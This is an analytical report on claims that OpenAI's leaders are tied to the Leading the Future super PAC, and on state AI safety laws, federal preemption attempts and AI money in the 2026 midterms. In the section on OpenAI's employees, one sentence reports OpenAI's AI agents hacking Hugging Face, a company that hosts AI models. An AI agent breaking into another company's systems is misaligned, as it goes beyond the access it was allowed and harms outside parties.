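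Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other pretended to be one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts that the pair had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

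Lovely's article contains little new reporting and mostly assembles what others had published or posted online. The evidence for OpenAI's involvement varies widely in quality.

### What is documented

Brockman's donations are public record, although Lovely credits him alone with the $25 million that he and his wife gave together. Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which makes it harder to treat them as purely personal.

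Lehane's role in creating LTF is also well established. The Wall Street Journal reported that he, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need for industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" LTF. He told the magazine that he was "not involved" in LTF's daily operations or decisions, hadn't given it feedback since the launch, and had tried to let it be "their own independent outside thing."

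Lehane also said that OpenAI does not "directly" fund any super PACs. Lovely wrote that he would leave the significance of that word to the reader, which hints at indirect funding without evidence. He missed a more useful report from The Information, which, according to Lapowsky, had written that Lehane "provides informal advice" to LTF. That is hard to reconcile with what Lehane told WIRED, unless the advice did not concern LTF's campaigns or had stopped by then.

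### What people in Washington say

Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote on X that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants. He said this was because OpenAI executives fund the group. If he is right, OpenAI gets both LTF's political influence and the blame for LTF's actions, whether or not it asks for the influence. But this is one person's account of what congressional staff believe, and the staff could be mistaken about who directs LTF.

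On May 3, 2026, Leamer texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." (Lovely dates the text to June, when Transformer published it.) When later asked who did what, Leamer wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say," but he dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group.

Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied against the moratorium. Still, LTF disputed the claims in the texts but did not dispute that Leamer had sent them. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money went to LTF and could have reached Build American AI from there. This would fit both the texts and the denials, but nobody has confirmed it.

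Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to co-lead LTF. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied it when asked. Lovely relied instead on Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, who pointed out that Lehane and Vlasto had worked closely at Fairshake. Calvin knows the subject but is not neutral, since OpenAI served him with a subpoena at home in 2025.

### Could OpenAI's leaders stop it?

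Lovely suggested that Brockman and Lehane could redirect or stop LTF. He cited Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, who wrote on X that, as he understood it, LTF would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could kill it. Page asked to be corrected if he was wrong, and Lovely noted that no one had done so. That silence is weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff may have had other reasons not to argue in public. Lovely asked whether Brockman and Lehane were "powerless to redirect or stop it now," but got no answer from either man.

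A partial answer came three weeks later, on September 30, when the Times published a Slack message from June. In it, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship" and had no plans to donate more (quoted in Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Brockman evidently thought he might have some influence. But LTF carried on without his second $25 million, and its network still had $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny. Because Andreessen Horowitz was funding LTF, it isn't obvious that either Brockman or Lehane could have shut it down.

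### OpenAI's denials and LTF's replies

OpenAI gave its fullest answer on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded political committee, and would be open about any change. It said employees could donate or give political advice in their personal capacities but then spoke only for themselves, and that this applied to the Brockmans' engagement with LTF. OpenAI said that it did not direct LTF and could not see into its workings, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also said that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not disguise paid campaigns as grassroots ones (astroturfing).

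Obsolete, Transformer and Gizmodo carried shorter replies:

| Date (2026) | Who replied | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI, to the Times | The company and the super PAC were separate entities |
| May | OpenAI, to WIRED | It had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had given them no funding "or any other support" |
| May 28 | Brockman | The money came from him and his wife personally |
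| June | OpenAI, to Transformer | Neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. Lehane gave advice when LTF was starting up but had no current involvement |
| June | LTF, to Transformer | No group in the network had ever received OpenAI money, and Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions |

OpenAI did not respond to Lovely, who had sent his questions only the afternoon before he published.

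These denials do not rule out all involvement. The June 1 statement does not mention Lehane, although he leads OpenAI's policy work and had advised on creating LTF. Whether the company gave "any other support" depends on whether his advice counts. The Brockmans could also truthfully say they never donated to Build American AI even if LTF passed some of their money to it.

Nobody has produced evidence of a payment from OpenAI to LTF or Build American AI. Any donation from OpenAI to LTF should appear in LTF's federal filings. Build American AI does not publish a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot confirm or rule out a payment there. There is also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI chooses LTF's targets, approves its ads or ordered the influencer campaign. The marketing agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer.

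Lovely did not claim to have found a payment or proof of daily control. He overreached when he concluded that OpenAI's leaders want to "kill regulations using any means necessary." The day before, Lehane (2026) had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI could say such things in public while its president funds efforts against them, which is roughly what Lovely suspected, but he did not address Lehane's statement.

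LTF's positions had also changed by then. Transformer reported that Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill, shortly after OpenAI did, and that LTF endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. Perhaps OpenAI had some influence over LTF after all, or perhaps LTF was retreating from an unpopular position. If OpenAI was behind the changes, it was using its influence to make LTF friendlier to regulation.

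### The argument about employees

Lovely thinks the denials are meant for OpenAI's own employees, which would give them a purpose even if Washington already treats LTF as OpenAI's voice. AI researchers are scarce, so a company that loses their trust can lose them to a competitor. He thinks this is also why OpenAI was fairly open in July about its AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, hiding the attack would have turned OpenAI's staff against it. Keeping employees from feeling responsible for LTF would therefore be "a victory even if they can't convince anyone else." Lovely had already written about the power of AI workers in a May article for Obsolete, prompted by Google DeepMind's British staff voting to unionize over issues other than pay.

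Other reporting also suggests that the company had its staff in mind. One employee told Transformer that colleagues had raised concerns about LTF and had pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship at a tense meeting in May. The June 1 statement came soon after. Citing internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026) reported in the Semafor article *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed the statement for employees that day. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about LTF.

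The post also had an audience beyond employees. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased that he and his colleagues could now show it to congressional staff. OpenAI also had to consider its public reputation, and LTF was becoming a liability even among politicians. In September, more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged party leaders to refuse LTF's money, according to Yildirim.

Some OpenAI employees plainly didn't believe the company, so the headline's second half, that only its employees seem to, is too sweeping. According to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by Stan, employees criticized Brockman's donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to LTF. If OpenAI meant the separation to keep its staff calm, it had only partly worked by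 the time Lovely wrote.

His point about the employees' leverage has held up better. In the June message, Brockman said he felt "terrible" that LTF had become "so much of a distraction for people here." That suggests his colleagues' anger weighed on him, though he also faced criticism from outside. The Guardrails Alliance credited both kinds of pressure for his decision to stop giving, while Lovely's Semafor headline credited the employees alone. The Brockmans and LTF declined to comment to the Times.

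## State laws, federal preemption and elections since July 2025

Lovely argued in June 2025 that the moratorium was a gamble because the attempt itself would make Democrats less willing to help the industry fight state bills. Within six months of the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium, the Democratic governors of California and New York had signed AI safety laws. Both laws were weaker than the original bills, so the evidence for his prediction is mixed.

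### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. For SB 53, he drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened after the veto, and the law mostly requires disclosure. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of such risks.

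SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down, but SB 53 does not. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the bill's requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

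New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium. Tech companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage, besides model size | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million |
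| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Hochul kept the short reporting deadline and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly New York will enforce it.

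Lovely was right that the industry would struggle to get Democrats to kill these bills, but it is much harder to show that the moratorium was the reason. Newsom might well have signed SB 53 anyway, because it was milder than SB 1047, followed advice he had asked for, and had the support of a leading AI company. The industry could also benefit from changes to a bill without a veto. Hochul, a Democrat acting after the supposed backlash, removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent.

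### Preemption after the Senate vote

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, which makes it useful for passing measures that might fail alone. Trump publicly supported the idea, but members of both parties objected, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on it in early December.

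Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that directed his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold money from them, according to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). Some of the money was broadband funding from the BEAD program, which Ted Cruz had tried to use in the same way that summer. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or count on states being afraid to lose the money. Sanders and Schneier, who support state regulation, therefore overstated the order's effect when they wrote that it "neutered" the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

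The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burdened AI but would have left some subjects, including child safety, to the states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and holds that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

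In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the moratorium in 2025, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal framework for regulating AI that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

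Trahan's involvement counts somewhat against Lovely's prediction, because a Democrat was now willing to publicly support preemption. But she paired it with federal rules and a much shorter time limit, which was a large concession from the industry's allies, who had backed a ten-year ban.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the state laws still stood. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any such standard might still override state laws, though Democrats would help set its terms.

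### Anthropic and Public First

By 2026, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had set up Public First, a network to counter LTF. The blogger danieleth wrote in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that it planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million on the 2026 elections. He had earlier predicted that the AI industry would become about as dominant in politics as crypto unless something changed, and he thought Public First was such a change.

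Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) later reported that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, gave nearly $10 million in one reporting period to an allied super PAC that supported Alex Bores. Public First Action and Build American AI are both dark money groups.

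Lovely's September 2026 article on LTF mentions neither Public First nor Anthropic's donation, and no Obsolete headline between October 2025 and September 2026 mentions Anthropic's political money. This is a gap in his coverage. Anthropic gave as a company, so it can't disown its donation the way OpenAI can disown Brockman's. It also supports rules that LTF opposed, but it is still an AI company paying to influence who will regulate it. Lovely's newsletter has received money from a fund that shares Anthropic's stated concern about catastrophic risks, which gives him another reason to examine both sides' donors.

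### The Bores race

LTF named Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 23, 2026, primary would effectively decide who held it. LTF spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Counting other groups, three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

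Micah Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote, and Bores, whom LTF had wanted to defeat, came second with about 35 percent. LTF had also shown other legislators that writing an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. The other side outspent LTF by more than two to one. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion."

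Others thought LTF's attacks had helped Bores. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that Bores had gained support after LTF targeted him and that crypto's methods did not work for AI. The Information called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" because LTF had turned a little-noticed local race into national news. Bores said it showed that an issue people had considered minor was "at the forefront." In an article on Encode AI's website, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" and claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from LTF.

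Carson had an obvious reason to describe a defeat this way, and OpenAI was also under pressure from its own employees. There is better evidence that LTF's attacks made Bores famous, but the $19 million his allies spent on him also raised his profile. Nobody can say how he would have done if neither side had spent money on the race.

The race looks worse for LTF because the winner, Lasher, was also a state assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he campaigned on AI safety. LTF spent $8.1 million to keep one supporter of the law out of Congress, and another supporter won. If LTF meant to scare legislators away from such bills, Bores's defeat served that purpose, but Lasher's victory showed that a politician could back the same law and win.

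### LTF's record in other races

LTF's Republican super PAC, American Mission, helped three candidates win crowded primaries in Texas in March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The group paid for almost half of the advertising supporting one of them, Chris Gober. Axios contrasted these wins with mixed results for Public First, whose $1.6 million had probably helped the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee to a lead of just over 1,000 votes. Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026).

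By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates LTF had backed had won their primaries, two were still awaiting theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

We can't learn much from win rates like these, because a super PAC can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. Molly White, the writer who runs Tech Influence Watch, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how it improved the apparent record of Fairshake, the crypto network that LTF copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. The crypto industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio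 out of the Senate, and he won.

LTF's general election spending looked similar, with about $10 million going mostly to safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat after calling her "Data Center Darline."

| Race in 2026 | Money from LTF's network | Result |
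|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th district, Republican primary | About $747,000 for Chris Gober, through late February | Won |
| Texas 8th district, Republican primary | About $511,000 for Jessica Steinmann, through late February | Won |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate, general election | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost |

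AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch. LTF finished with just over $20 million in the bank, down from $31 million in July. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

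By the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). These national figures are weaker evidence about LTF than they seem, because they combine its spending with that of other groups. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) had reported the day before that about $170.5 million of the two industries' $250 million came from crypto groups, and the AI portion also includes Public First's spending.

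Republicans also did poorly in the election. Stan notes that in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. If candidates with Anthropic-funded support lost alongside candidates with LTF's support, their party probably mattered more than their views on AI. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. That opposition made it risky for candidates to appear friendly to the industry, but it doesn't show how many people based their vote on AI regulation.

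Legislators therefore did not come to fear LTF's spending as they had seemed to fear Fairshake's after 2024. This fits Lovely's view that the industry had overreached, but it doesn't show that the 2025 moratorium caused LTF's failure. Most voters had probably never heard of the moratorium, and data centers gave them a more immediate reason to dislike AI companies.

### Organize, use workers' leverage, and stop

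For most of the time he was writing his book, Lovely's main recommendation was that governments "build a pause button," a way to halt AI development if it became too dangerous. He had dropped the idea by July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

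Lovely welcomed their letter but thought it inadequate. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in Obsolete, he explained that a pause button had appealed to him mainly because it was hard to object to. He now objected to the industry's goal of building machines that can do everyone's work, which he calls "the Obsoleting Project." Obedient machines would not reassure him, because he expects despots and their imitators to control them. He concluded that people should stop the project altogether, and that they could if they "get organized." The Guardian ran his September article under the headline "It's time to shut it down."

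He looks to the general public and the industry's own workers for the power to do this. He believes most of the public would reject the project if they understood it, and his publisher describes the book as offering "a plan for deciding its future democratically." He wrote in May that AI workers' power was "near its peak," presumably because AI will take over more of their work.

The two groups may not want the same thing. The employees who signed the July letter asked for a way to slow down if necessary, not for an end to their industry. OpenAI's staff gave up nothing when they helped push Brockman away from LTF, but a halt would end the work many of them joined the company to do. Lovely dropped a proposal that his most powerful potential allies already supported when he replaced the pause button with a demand to stop.

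The reviews quoted on Lovely's website are mostly favorable to the book. Christopher Webb wrote in Jacobin that it proposes "some sensible ideas." The introduction to his review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), adds that Lovely's alternative will require constraining the power of tech companies. Voters who reject a local data center might help do that, but they haven't said they want AI research to end.

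Supporters of faster development object instead that China would carry on if the United States stopped. Lovely's earlier answer, that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States, works against people who oppose all regulation. It is a weaker defense of a complete halt, because China also encourages its AI companies to catch up. A lasting halt would need China's agreement and a way to verify that both countries were complying.
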